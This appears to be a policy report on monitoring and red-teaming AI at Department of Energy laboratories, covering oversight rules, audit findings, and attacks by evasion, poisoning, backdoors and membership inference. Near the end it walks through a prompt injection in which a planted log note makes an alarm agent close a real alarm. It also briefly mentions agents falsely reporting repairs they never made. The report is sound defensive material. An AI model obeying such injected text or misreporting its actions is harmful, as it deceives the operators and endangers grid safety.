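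Both OMB's memorandum and the Department's policy exclude AI in national security systems, which are broadly computers used for intelligence, military or weapons work or for handling classified information. The models whose failure could do the most harm therefore need separate rules.

### What the June 2026 memorandum adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum applies to every agency that uses national security systems, including the Department of Energy, and its main aim is faster adoption of AI.

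The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as everything from preparing for a loss of performance or data to recovering from one, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. With a single process for both causes, someone at a weapons laboratory who noticed a model's answers getting worse could report it without first deciding whether to call the model's developers or the security office. But the term appears only in the memorandum's list of definitions, and no provision in the public text orders an agency to set up such a process, though a classified annex or later guidance might.

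A more binding definition comes from the White House, which requires the AI that agencies adopt for national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it. This requirement applies to the system's design, so an agency could meet it by buying a model with excellent logs, even if it assigned nobody to read them.

The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had until 3 September to issue a policy for AI in those systems, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate. By 3 October, defence and intelligence officials had to submit baseline security practices and standard testing methods to the White House. The Secretary of Energy has a coordinating role in the policy but not in the practices and testing methods, even though three of the Department's laboratories look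 after nuclear weapons. The public may not be able to tell whether officials met the October deadline, because the White House reviews both documents before publication and some of the testing methods may be classified.

The White House also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps with monitoring because if a model's answers change overnight and the vendor could not have updated it, staff can rule out one of the most common innocent explanations.

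The restriction could also delay repairs. If a vendor fixes a prompt injection flaw for its commercial customers and a laboratory takes ten days to approve the update, the laboratory stays exposed for those ten days. A contract could avoid most of this delay by naming someone who can approve urgent repairs at any hour. A laboratory would also want to be able to ask the vendor to cut off a stolen account immediately, as Anthropic did with the accounts behind the 2025 campaign.

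How much the restriction matters depends on who runs the model. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer, where OpenAI presumably cannot change them remotely. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can change it, but it is unclear whether an office assistant is something people "depend on for their missions".

### What the Inspector General found

The Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal but independent watchdog, published three relevant reports between December 2025 and May 2026. The published findings concern the records, contracts and security staff that AI monitoring depends on; none concerns a failing AI model.

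The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) found that the Department had no central organisation for collecting and comparing cyber data in real time. Various contractors were still assessing their security against outdated requirements, even though the Department had ordered them to follow the latest federal guidance. Officials often replied that they had too little or no money for new requirements.

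Some officials were also unsure who was in charge of cybersecurity. Certain sites took direction from the local federal offices that oversee them but not from the Department's Chief Information Officer. If a model appeared to have been compromised, the laboratory might lose hours finding out who had the authority to switch it off.

The Department had begun to respond by setting up an Enterprise Cybersecurity Collaboration Office to provide a central view of its data, and an official said that dashboards would follow in October 2025. But it had also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, or over a fifth. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported a shortage of cyber staff but did not say how many of the employees who left had worked on cybersecurity.

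*Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, March 2026) reported 33 findings for the previous financial year, 13 of which repeated earlier ones. Weaknesses in access controls arose partly because managers had not responded to changing risks or noticed that people had access they did not need. The inspectors warned that someone could modify data without authorisation. In an AI system, such changes could poison the training data.

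Managers agreed with most of the findings, but managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations. The inspectors replied that their test results supported all nine, and kept them open. The details are not public, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, an evaluation for the 2024 financial year found that the Department had closed only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations.

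The accounting firm KPMG did the third review. Its public summary, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), describes outdated contracts and policies, an incomplete risk-monitoring programme, and an incomplete inventory of information systems. Management accepted all 11 recommendations and planned corrections.

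KPMG also found that the Department needed to do more to verify the information its offices send in response to data requests. The AI inventory depends on such a request. According to the Department's compliance plan, "proven processes and tools" made the inventory complete. The summary does not identify which requests KPMG examined, so the information for the AI inventory may have been verified better than most. But if the Department lacks a full list of its computer systems, it is hard to be confident that it has a full list of the AI running on them.

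### The case for local control

The way the laboratories work helps explain their resistance. The government hired contractors to run them partly for the contractors' expertise. The threats also differ between an accelerator, a weapons design network and a public website. The Department's cybersecurity order lets the heads of its offices adapt security measures to their missions, equipment and acceptable risks. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some site officials have described instructions from the Chief Information Officer as "unfunded mandates". If headquarters orders a new monitoring system without funding it, a laboratory may have to take staff from a task that matters more at that site.

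Local staff can diagnose drift more easily because they have the purchase records and visitor lists that often explain it. A central store of every laboratory's security data would also be an attractive target for intruders.

Central monitoring can reveal an attack spread too thinly for any single laboratory to detect, however skilled its staff. Suppose that each of the 17 laboratories averages one odd request to an AI assistant per week, and an attacker then sends one more to each. A laboratory that receives two has little reason to worry, since two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of ordinary weeks. Together, the laboratories receive 34 instead of 17. If the ordinary requests are independent, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 weeks.

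Headquarters could spot this attack with only a weekly count from each site in a common format. The laboratories could keep the underlying requests, decide what was normal, and investigate. The disagreement over control is therefore easier to settle for detection than for other security decisions, as long as someone pays for the common format.

Laboratories need flexibility, but they should still be assessed against current requirements, because a laboratory that adapts a current rule to its equipment has at least considered the current threat. Headquarters may be partly at fault, though, because KPMG found outdated contracts, and a contractor may be doing exactly what an old contract requires. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory contract safeguards for AI in May, in response to an OMB memorandum on unbiased AI. The Department could use a similar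 letter to require monitoring.

### Who would notice a failing model

The rules assign responsibility for four common kinds of laboratory AI very differently.

| AI system | Duty to monitor its performance | Who would probably notice a failure first |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot at Oak Ridge | Encouraged where practicable | Users, or security staff if it leaked data |
| Detector on an unclassified network | Required if high-impact | Analysts who test it with known attacks |
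| Model used only to carry out research | None under M-25-21 | Scientists who compare it with experiments |
| Model in a classified weapons system | Set by separate national security policy | Staff at the weapons laboratory |

The Department of Energy makes users of generative AI responsible for checking its output, which is a reasonable way to catch individual mistakes but a poor way to detect drift. If 500 people at a laboratory each get 20 answers a week from Copilot, and the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, each person goes from two wrong answers every five weeks to four. Few would notice. Across the laboratory, weekly errors rise from 200 to 400, which would be obvious to anyone who collected the figures, but the policy does not require anyone to do so.

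If a compromised assistant did something conspicuous, such as sending documents to an outside address, the laboratory's security staff might catch it sooner, with the same tools they use for any other leak. They would have much more trouble detecting a model that an attacker had altered to give slightly wrong advice, because the network traffic would look normal. Only repeated testing against questions with known answers would be likely to expose it, and the rules require such testing only for high-impact AI.

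The intrusion detector is more likely to be tested because security analysts have a professional reason to test it. It may also count as high-impact, since OMB's list includes the security of government facilities, but the memorandum does not specify whether this includes their computer networks. If the owner decides that it covers only physical security, testing the detector is voluntary, as it is for Copilot.

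Even a laboratory that caught a compromised model might not warn the others in time. The generative AI policy requires staff to report an unexpected incident involving high-impact AI to the Chief AI Officer if the incident has a legal, binding or similarly significant effect. An attack the laboratory stopped might have no such effect, and other reporting rules might treat it as a routine security event. If the other 16 laboratories used the same model, they might learn of the attack only if someone at the first laboratory thought to call them.

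## Testing predictive models for weaknesses: Mjölnir and Lantern

Testing a model on questions with known answers can show that it has become less accurate, but not how it would behave if someone tried to fool it. To learn that, staff have to attack the model themselves. In April 2026, the Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed to do this for models that help plan and run the energy system.

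### What Mjölnir measures

A user uploads a model and runs attacks on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder compromises part of the system. To test a model that forecasts electricity demand, a user might alter the weather data, try to work out which customers' records the developers used for training, and cut off the temperature readings.

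Testers can run the same attacks on every model, so a utility choosing between two products can see which is more robust and by how much. The intended users also include grid operators, vendors and the national laboratories. No results from Mjölnir are public, so outsiders cannot tell how well it finds weaknesses or which attacks it uses.

Mjölnir is part of AI-FORTS, a CESER programme whose three pillars closely match the three tasks in NIST's Cyber AI Profile. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* calls them "Secure From AI" (defending against attackers who use AI), "Secure With AI" (using AI to detect and respond to intruders) and "Secure AI" (hardening the AI in energy systems). Mjölnir mainly belongs under "Secure AI". The department's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes Sandia's C2E2, a defensive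 tool in the same programme that helps utilities detect cyber threats and locate their source.

### How an evasion test works

An evasion test needs a limit on what the attacker may change, since someone who could replace the whole input could get almost any answer. Testers often set a number ε, the largest amount by which the attacker may change any one input. Accuracy under attack is then the share of test cases in which

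f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where f is the model, x is the original input, y is the correct answer and δᵢ is the change to input number i.

For example, an intrusion detector might multiply each of 100 inputs by a weight, add up the results, and raise an alert if the total is above 1. Each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.05. To hide an attack, the intruder lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.005 off the score, so the score falls by

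100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

If each input instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.05. A model can therefore tolerate noisy sensors well and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

If the detector normally catches 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, but 300 of those score less than 0.5 above the threshold, an intruder could hide all 300, cutting the detection rate from 99 per cent to 69 per cent.

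This calculation is exact because the detector only adds things up. Neural networks are more complicated, so testers usually search for a harmful change by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that increases the error and trimming any change that exceeds the limit. This search may miss a harmful change that a better search would find, so the accuracy that testers measure is only an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack.

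The limit also has to reflect which inputs an attacker can reach. Changing ten of the detector's inputs by 0.5 each moves the score as far as changing all 100 by 0.05. Someone who has taken over one weather feed can make a few large changes, while someone inside the sensor network might prefer many small ones. A model that withstands one of these attackers may fail against the other.

### Attacks on models of the power grid

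Researchers have published attacks on the kinds of model that Mjölnir is meant to test. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used a supercomputer at Los Alamos to attack a neural network that estimates how power flows through a grid. Such networks give an answer faster than solving the physical equations would. The test grid had 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

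Parker searched for operating conditions in which the network's answer was far from the equations'. The network's average squared error was 0.0003 on its 48,600 training examples and 0.7 on the 87 points that the search found, more than 2,000 times as high. At 64 of these points, the network predicted an acceptable voltage (at least 94 per cent of nominal) when the true voltage was 90 per cent or lower, so an operator who trusted it would have thought the grid was within its limits.

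Most of those 64 points differed from a training example in only one or two inputs. In one case, Parker changed the voltage at a single bus by 4 per cent of the nominal level. Such conditions can arise without false data, because a grid could drift into one by itself or an intruder who controlled some generators could push it there.

The search for these misleading voltages failed in 26 of 90 attempts, possibly because of the limits of the search software rather than the strength of the network. Parker also kept customers' demand fixed, and expects that letting it vary would reveal worse points.

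Even a tiny error in a model can do a lot of harm. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates the recovery of a local grid after a blackout. Operators divide the grid into microgrids, sections that can run independently, and reconnect customers in stages according to a demand forecast. The forecast relies on weather data from outside services, and an attacker might be able to alter that data in transit.

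Chao and colleagues wrote an attack that changes only the most influential entries in 72 hours of weather data. Altering four entries was enough to make one microgrid's restoration plan fail at the second stage, leaving 81 per cent of its load without power. In a run with eight altered entries, the forecast for that stage was 2,822 kilowatts and the true load was 2,844, an error of less than 1 per cent, which would count as excellent in an ordinary accuracy test. The plan failed because the adjustable generators could not increase their output quickly enough to cover the difference. The simulation held the other generators to their planned output, so real operators might have saved part of the load by adjusting them.

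The damage was much smaller in Kortmann and Cramer (2026), *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* They studied factories that save money by running energy-hungry processes when electricity is cheap. They trained a neural network to forecast German electricity prices, then altered its inputs. One attack was designed to make expensive hours look cheap. They also removed obvious signs of tampering, such as solar power at night. When the changes were too small for a person to notice easily, the factories kept about 90 per cent of their savings.

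That figure may be optimistic, because the attack was designed to spoil the price forecast, not the production schedule that depends on it. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the changes mattered more than their size, and they recommend designing future attacks around the schedule. Such an attack would presumably cost the factories more.

These two studies suggest that testers should follow an attack through to the decision it affects. The Department of Energy says that Mjölnir helps users understand how attacks could affect energy applications, but has not published how it measures those effects.

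### Testing for leaked training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can work because models are often more accurate on examples they were trained on. If a laboratory's model predicts the strength of most alloys to within 5 per cent, but one unusual alloy's to within 0.1 per cent, that alloy was probably in the training set. An attacker who knew the alloy's strength from another source would learn that the laboratory had studied it, which may be what the laboratory most needs to keep secret.

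To run the test, staff might take 1,000 training records and 1,000 similar records that the developers left out, and measure how well the attack tells them apart. Random guessing would be right half the time. An attack that labels 600 of the training records and 400 of the others as training data is right 60 per cent of the time. Testers often report the attacker's advantage, which is the percentage of training records labelled as training data minus the percentage of other records given that label, here 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points.

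An attack with low overall accuracy can still expose a serious leak. Suppose another attack labels only 51 records as training data and is right about 50 of them. Its overall accuracy is about 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, but the attacker can be almost certain about those 50 records. Testers should therefore also report how many training records an attack can identify with very few false positives. In this example, it identifies 5 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

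The training records and the other records need to be alike. If all the training records date from 2024 and all the others from 2026, an attack could succeed by recognising the year, and the test would overstate the leak. The testers also need to know which records the developers used for training, and a weapons laboratory may not want to put that information on a shared testbed.

Fixing one weakness can make another worse. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that training a model too heavily on attack examples could make it easier to extract information about its training data. A laboratory that hardens a model against evasion should therefore repeat the leakage test.

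### Testing for poisoning and backdoors

Staff can test a model's sensitivity to poisoning by tampering with a copy of its training data, training a second model on the copy and comparing the two. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates such attacks on electricity forecasting by raising or lowering a random selection of past demand figures by a set percentage. If 20 per cent of the figures are 30 per cent too high, the record as a whole is about 6 per cent too high, and a simple forecasting model trained on it will overestimate demand by about the same amount, which wastes money. Lowering the figures would instead make the model underestimate demand, which could contribute to blackouts.

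This test shows how much damage poisoned data could do, but it does not show whether anyone has already poisoned the data. It requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, which a laboratory that bought a finished model may not have.

Testers can look for a backdoor in a finished model by running a trigger search. They choose a wrong answer, such as "healthy" for a failing substation, and compute the smallest change that produces this answer across many different inputs. They then repeat the search for every other answer the model can give. If most answers require changing 30 values in each input and one requires changing only two, someone may have planted a backdoor that produces that answer.

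Trying every possible trigger is feasible only when triggers use very few inputs. If a model has 100 inputs and each can take ten values, there are about 162 million possible triggers that use three inputs. A computer running a million tests a second could try them all in under three minutes. Trying all those that use eight inputs would take almost 600,000 years. Practical searches therefore use the model's gradients to decide where to look, which is much faster but can miss a well-hidden trigger.

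The National Academies called testing against all possible triggers "intractable" and noted that attackers have developed ways to hide them. A trigger might be a sequence of voltages over several hours, which a search for small changes to a single reading would not find. In the research proposal *Enabling Live Behavioral Monitoring of Mission-Critical AI Systems*, doctoral student Oygenblik warns that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the model's code rather than its weights, and argues that earlier research on testing mostly overlooked this.

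A search that finds no backdoors is evidence only against the kinds of trigger it can detect. Testers can estimate its coverage by planting their own backdoors and counting how many it finds. If it finds 19 of 20 small triggers but only 2 of 20 that unfold over several hours, a clean result is fairly good evidence that the model has no small triggers, but almost no evidence that it has no slow ones.

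The National Academies recommend a related exercise in which testers simulate a backdoor attack and check that the system monitoring the deployed model detects it. Monitoring could still miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so laboratories also have to control who can alter their models and training data.

### Tools at Oak Ridge and the National Laboratory of the Rockies

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research built Lantern, a workbench for attacking a model with one input at a time. Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the percentage of inputs in a large set that it makes a model misclassify. But an intruder trying to get past one camera needs only one attack to work and can spend days perfecting it, as Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lantern*.

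A Lantern user loads a model and an image, chooses an attack, marks the part of the image the attack may alter, and adjusts the settings while watching the result. Many of the attacks come from an open-source library of more than 30 evasion attacks. In one demonstration, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by altering only its bumper. In another, attacks on a face recognition model at first left conspicuous noise in the image but became subtle after some tuning.

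Lantern can show what a patient attacker might achieve, but a laboratory cannot tell from a success with one chosen image how often its model would fail. Young and colleagues published these image examples without robustness figures for any model, and neither example involved the power grid.

Photon, a newer tool from the same centre, automates the tuning. It starts with published attacks, refines those that work and keeps looking for new weaknesses, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. Several attack programs run at once and share their results. Photon stops when it can no longer make the model perform worse. This may mean that the model has no further weaknesses, or that the search failed to find them.

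Speed is the main attraction. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said that people take "months and months" to assess a model that an agency may need to deploy within one month. On Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, Photon can try 60,000 prompts an hour designed to make a language model break its rules. Oak Ridge's announcement, which Jamison (2026) covered in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, does not report weaknesses found in any particular model or give figures for predictive models.

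The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is working with Cornell Tech on a standard procedure for red teaming, meaning authorised attacks on one's own systems. The work is part of a CESER project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which aims to build AI that detects and counters cyberattacks on small power sources connected to local grids. The red team will work with the developers of these defensive models to attack them. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, updated in February 2026, describes the procedure as still in development and gives no results.

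### Attackers who adapt

If a testbed always runs the same attacks, a model can do well by resisting only those. The National Academies found that defences are designed to stop known attacks and "are not effective for novel attacks". Real attackers can study a defence and change their methods, so a fixed test may make a model look more robust than it is.

*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with a model that judges whether the voltage in a grid will recover in the first seconds after a fault. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the model was right more than 99 per cent of the time on ordinary data. Small changes to the voltage readings reduced its accuracy to about 20 per cent with one attack method and eventually made it fail completely with the other two. After Li and colleagues trained the model on attack examples, its accuracy averaged 95.43 per cent across the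 three kinds of attack.

However, they generated the attack examples and mixed them with ordinary data before dividing the mixture into training and test sets. The test therefore measured how well the model resisted attacks very similar to those in its training. To find out how robust the hardened model is, Li and colleagues would need to look for weaknesses in it, as a real attacker would. There is reason to doubt that it would still reach 95 per cent. In a 2024 account of its research on image classifiers, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that the best earlier methods had withstood only about 70 per cent of attacks on a standard set of images. Results for images may not apply to voltages, but hardening has rarely worked as well as it appeared to in Li and colleagues' test.

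The effort of adapting an attack gives a laboratory some protection. Without direct access to a model, an attacker can estimate the effect of each input by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the model's answers. Chao and colleagues' attack could choose among 288 inputs, four weather measurements for each of 72 hours. At two queries each, a single step of the search would take 576 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch that step to almost six days, and the laboratory might notice hundreds of nearly identical requests.

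The attacker may be able to avoid these limits by practising on a similar model, because attacks that fool one model often fool another. AI agents could also do the tuning that a Lantern user does by hand. Photon already automates it for defenders, so it would be unwise to assume that only highly skilled attackers will adapt.

Supporters of fixed tests can argue that a buyer mostly wants to know which of two models is better, and that the more robust model may still come first even if both scores are too high. Chao and colleagues attacked two forecasting models with both a standard method and their own tailored one, so their results can be used to check this argument. The table gives the increase in squared error for three of their seven building types, with the tailored attack limited to ten entries.

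| Building type | Standard attack, LSTM model | Standard attack, CNN-LSTM model | Tailored attack, LSTM model | Tailored attack, CNN-LSTM model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-service restaurant | 0.78 | 1.18 | 2.26 | 3.91 |
| Small hotel | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 3.61 |
| Mid-rise apartments | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.169 | 1.165 |

The two attacks ranked the models in the same order for all seven building types, which supports the reply, but the margins between the models depended on the attack. For the small hotel, the standard attack increased the CNN-LSTM model's error by 18 per cent more than the LSTM model's, while the tailored attack increased it by more than two and a half times as much. For the apartments, a clear difference almost disappeared. A utility that tests with only standard attacks could therefore learn which of these models is more robust, but not by how much.

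In one of the four microgrids, the standard attack altered 72 entries without making the restoration plan fail, while the tailored attack made it fail by altering only eight. The failure was small, with about 1 per cent of the load unrestored, but a tester who used only the standard attack would have missed it.

Neither forecasting model had any special protection. Rankings are less trustworthy once vendors know which attacks a testbed uses, because a vendor can train its model to resist them. Suppose one model keeps 90 per cent accuracy under the testbed's attacks and another keeps 80 per cent. If a new attack reduces them to 40 and 65 per cent, a buyer who relied on the ranking has chosen the wrong model. A testbed can make this less likely by keeping some attacks secret and tailoring others to each model. Stormbreaker, CESER's later testbed for language models and agents, also goes beyond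 fixed tests.

For some models, such as the simple detector, mathematicians can prove that no change within the limit will alter the answer. These proofs give a lower bound on accuracy under attack, to compare with the upper bound found by attacking the model. If a proof covers 60 per cent of test cases and the best known attack leaves 75 per cent correct, the true accuracy under attack lies between the two. The National Academies noted in 2023 that such proofs worked only in restricted cases, often made models less accurate and could require a lot of computation, though the methods were improving.

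### Repairing a model and testing it again

A test is most useful when it shows developers what to change. Parker found that many of the damaging inputs had voltages close to their lower limit and suggested adding more examples near that limit to the training data. Chao and colleagues proposed changing the restoration plan instead of the model, so that generators with fixed output would carry more of the load early and adjustable ones would have spare capacity later. Operators could make this change even if a vendor owned the forecasting model and would not retrain it.

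The Department's Mjölnir announcement does not describe a procedure for warning others who use the same model. Such warnings need careful handling, because a detailed test report would give an intruder a working attack. The National Academies recommend isolating models, test data and testing tools for this reason.

After a model is repaired, testers should compute new attacks against it and check its accuracy on ordinary data, because hardening often reduces that accuracy. The announcement does not specify when to retest a model, but the way the attacks work suggests some sensible rules.

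| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, through retraining or a vendor's update | Ordinary accuracy, evasion, leakage and backdoors |
| The alert threshold | Ordinary accuracy and evasion |
| A sensor or outside data source | Ordinary accuracy, and evasion with a new limit on what an attacker can change |
| The software around the model | Ordinary accuracy and backdoors |
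| Who can send the model queries | Leakage and evasion |
| The equipment that depends on the model | The effect of an attack on decisions |
| Nothing, but researchers have published a new attack | The new attack |

The alert threshold is easy to overlook because changing it does not change the model. But if staff raise the simple detector's threshold from 1 to 1.2 to reduce false alarms, the evasion result for the old threshold no longer applies, because an intruder can now hide any attack that scores up to 1.7 instead of 1.5.

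A laboratory that retrains its intrusion detector every week could not repeat a full set of tailored attacks each time. It could add some stored evasion attacks to the recorded attacks it replays against each new version. It could then run the slower, tailored attacks only after major changes and at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, in case many small updates had together made the detector easier to fool.

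## Testing language models and agents before they act: Stormbreaker

Thousands of people at the national laboratories have access to commercial language models, and the laboratories are adding agents that can act on a model's output. These systems are harder to test than a demand forecast because they accept almost any text and because an agent's next action depends on the result of its last one. In July 2026, CESER and Lawrence Livermore released Stormbreaker, a testbed that extends Mjölnir to language models and agents.

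### Commercial models and the Genesis Mission

In May 2024, Sandia became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give its staff a chatbot for sensitive unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Lawrence Livermore later offered Claude to about 10,000 scientists and other staff (Anthropic, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*). The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on a classified network shared by all three weapons laboratories, for uses that include research on how plutonium ages. The laboratories also use OpenAI's models in hundreds of other applications (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

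A laboratory can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. Claude was then available at Livermore and in use or on trial at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). By April, court rulings had allowed Anthropic to work with agencies other than the Pentagon while the case continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A laboratory that loses access this way may have to test a replacement within weeks.

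Most of the new agents belong to the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes the mission as building a shared platform to train scientific models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) show the platform joining AI, computing, scientific data and automated facilities. An agent on such a platform could choose an experiment, have a robot carry it out and use the result to choose the next one.

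The Genesis Mission's first-year portfolio contained 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, put the cost at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. In December 2026, Darío Gil, the undersecretary who leads the mission, said the Department was working towards a broader network of agents across its laboratories (Dille).

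A presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) describes GridMind, a set of agents that help people analyse the power grid, as one of the laboratories' contributions. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agents run the engineering software that solves it. In *GridMind* (2025), every language model tested succeeded 100 per cent of the time at finding the best generator settings for a standard grid of 118 buses. Conventional programs did the arithmetic, so this result shows that the models could operate the software reliably. But because every model had a perfect score, the test cannot show which is best or what would make any of them fail.

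### What Stormbreaker varies

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends on at least six things: the model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment in which the agent works. A traditional benchmark varies only the model, giving each one the same problems. This allows a fair comparison between models, but it can fail to predict how an agent will perform at a real site.

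Stormbreaker has two main methods. Configuration transfer changes one or more of the parts in a controlled experiment and measures the effect. Limit discovery makes a task progressively harder until the model fails. Utilities, vendors and laboratories can use the testbed to judge how well AI would do a defensive job, or how much it would help an attacker. The Department's announcement includes no test results, so readers cannot yet judge how well either method predicts failures in the field.

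Both methods need a sound way to score the agent. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a fixed benchmark with 41 families of public tasks, scores the physical outcome of an action rather than the agent's description of it. An agent can write a convincing report of a repair it never made, so if it reports that it has brought a voltage back within limits, for example, the tester should calculate the voltage.

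### Configuration transfer: an invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an agent reads the alarms from a laboratory's substations, identifies the fault that caused them, and drafts a work order for the repair crew. Testers run it on 200 recorded episodes whose causes engineers already know, then change one part at a time.

| What testers change | Episodes diagnosed correctly, out of 200 |
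|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 |
| The model, for a newer one | 188 |
| The instructions, for a shorter version | 181 |
| The tools, by removing access to wiring diagrams | 122 |
| The environment, for a substation with another manufacturer's equipment | 138 |

A fixed benchmark would compare only the first two rows. The newer model's lead of four episodes could easily be due to chance, so staff would reasonably conclude that either model is good enough. They would not learn that the agent gets 31 per cent of episodes wrong at the second substation, or that it depends heavily on a diagram server that might be down during a power cut.

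The testers can then look for the cause. Suppose they add a glossary of the second manufacturer's alarm codes to the instructions, change nothing else, and the score rises from 138 to 180. The agent needed the glossary, and buying a better model might have achieved little. If the testers had also changed the model, they could not have told which change helped.

Changing one part at a time can miss how the parts interact. For example, the newer model might do slightly better at the first substation and much worse at the second. Three options for each of the six parts give 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Running 200 episodes on each takes 145,800 runs, or about 101 days on a single machine at a minute per run. Starting from one configuration and changing each part separately requires 13 configurations and takes about 43 hours. A laboratory could run this shorter set first, then test the combinations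 it expects to use.

### Limit discovery: an invented example

The same testers now want to know how many alarms the agent can handle at once. A single fault can set off many alarms as equipment disconnects, and a storm can cause several faults together. The testers decide in advance that accuracy below 90 per cent counts as failure, then keep adding alarms. These figures are also invented.

| Alarms per minute | Episodes diagnosed correctly |
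|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 80 | 95% |
| 160 | 91% |
| 320 | 64% |

The limit is between 160 and 320 alarms a minute. If accuracy falls steadily, the testers can try the midpoint, 240, and keep halving the interval. Four more tests would locate the limit to within 10 alarms a minute.

The agent would score 98 per cent on a benchmark built from ordinary days, with about 20 alarms a minute. The laboratory might then rely on it during a storm that produces 400 a minute, when operators have the least time to check its work. Once staff know the agent's limit, they can compare it with the worst storm on record and switch the agent off before alarms reach that limit.

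Testers should also record how the agent fails, since the accuracy figures don't distinguish between types of failure. An agent that reports that there are too many alarms to diagnose leaves the operators no worse off, but one that confidently names the wrong breaker could send a crew to the wrong building.

They should make the task harder in other ways, such as removing some alarms, making two sensors disagree or lengthening the job. Long jobs are especially hard for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a ten-step job without error about 90 per cent of the time, but a 70-step job slightly less than half the time. An agent that checks its own work can do better, and limit discovery would measure by how much.

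### How an injected instruction reaches an agent

The alarms so far have been difficult, but none has involved deliberate deception. To carry out a prompt injection attack, an attacker first needs somewhere to write text that the alarm agent will read. This could be the free-text notes in the maintenance log, which outside contractors can edit. The attacker adds a note that looks like a control room instruction, telling whoever handles a certain alarm to treat it as a test and close it.

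Later, a real fault sets off that alarm. The agent fetches the maintenance log to see whether anyone has been working on the equipment, and the software passes the operator's instructions, the alarm and the log to the model as one sequence of text. The model has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in the text reliably marks the note as coming from an outsider. If the model follows the note, the agent calls the tool that closes alarms, and the tool runs because the agent has permission to use it. The attacker had no permission to close alarms, but the system's records show an authorised account doing an ordinary job.

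Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm division, because a model processes its instructions and the document it is summarising in the same way. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in documents, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them.

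### Permissions, separation and logs

The most dependable defence is to give the agent few permissions. If the alarm agent can read logs and draft work orders but not close alarms, the planted note cannot make it close one. The agent might still describe the fault as a test, and a busy operator might believe it, but the alarm stays on the screen. Configuration transfer can help staff find permissions the agent does not need. If the agent is just as accurate without a tool, the laboratory should remove that tool.

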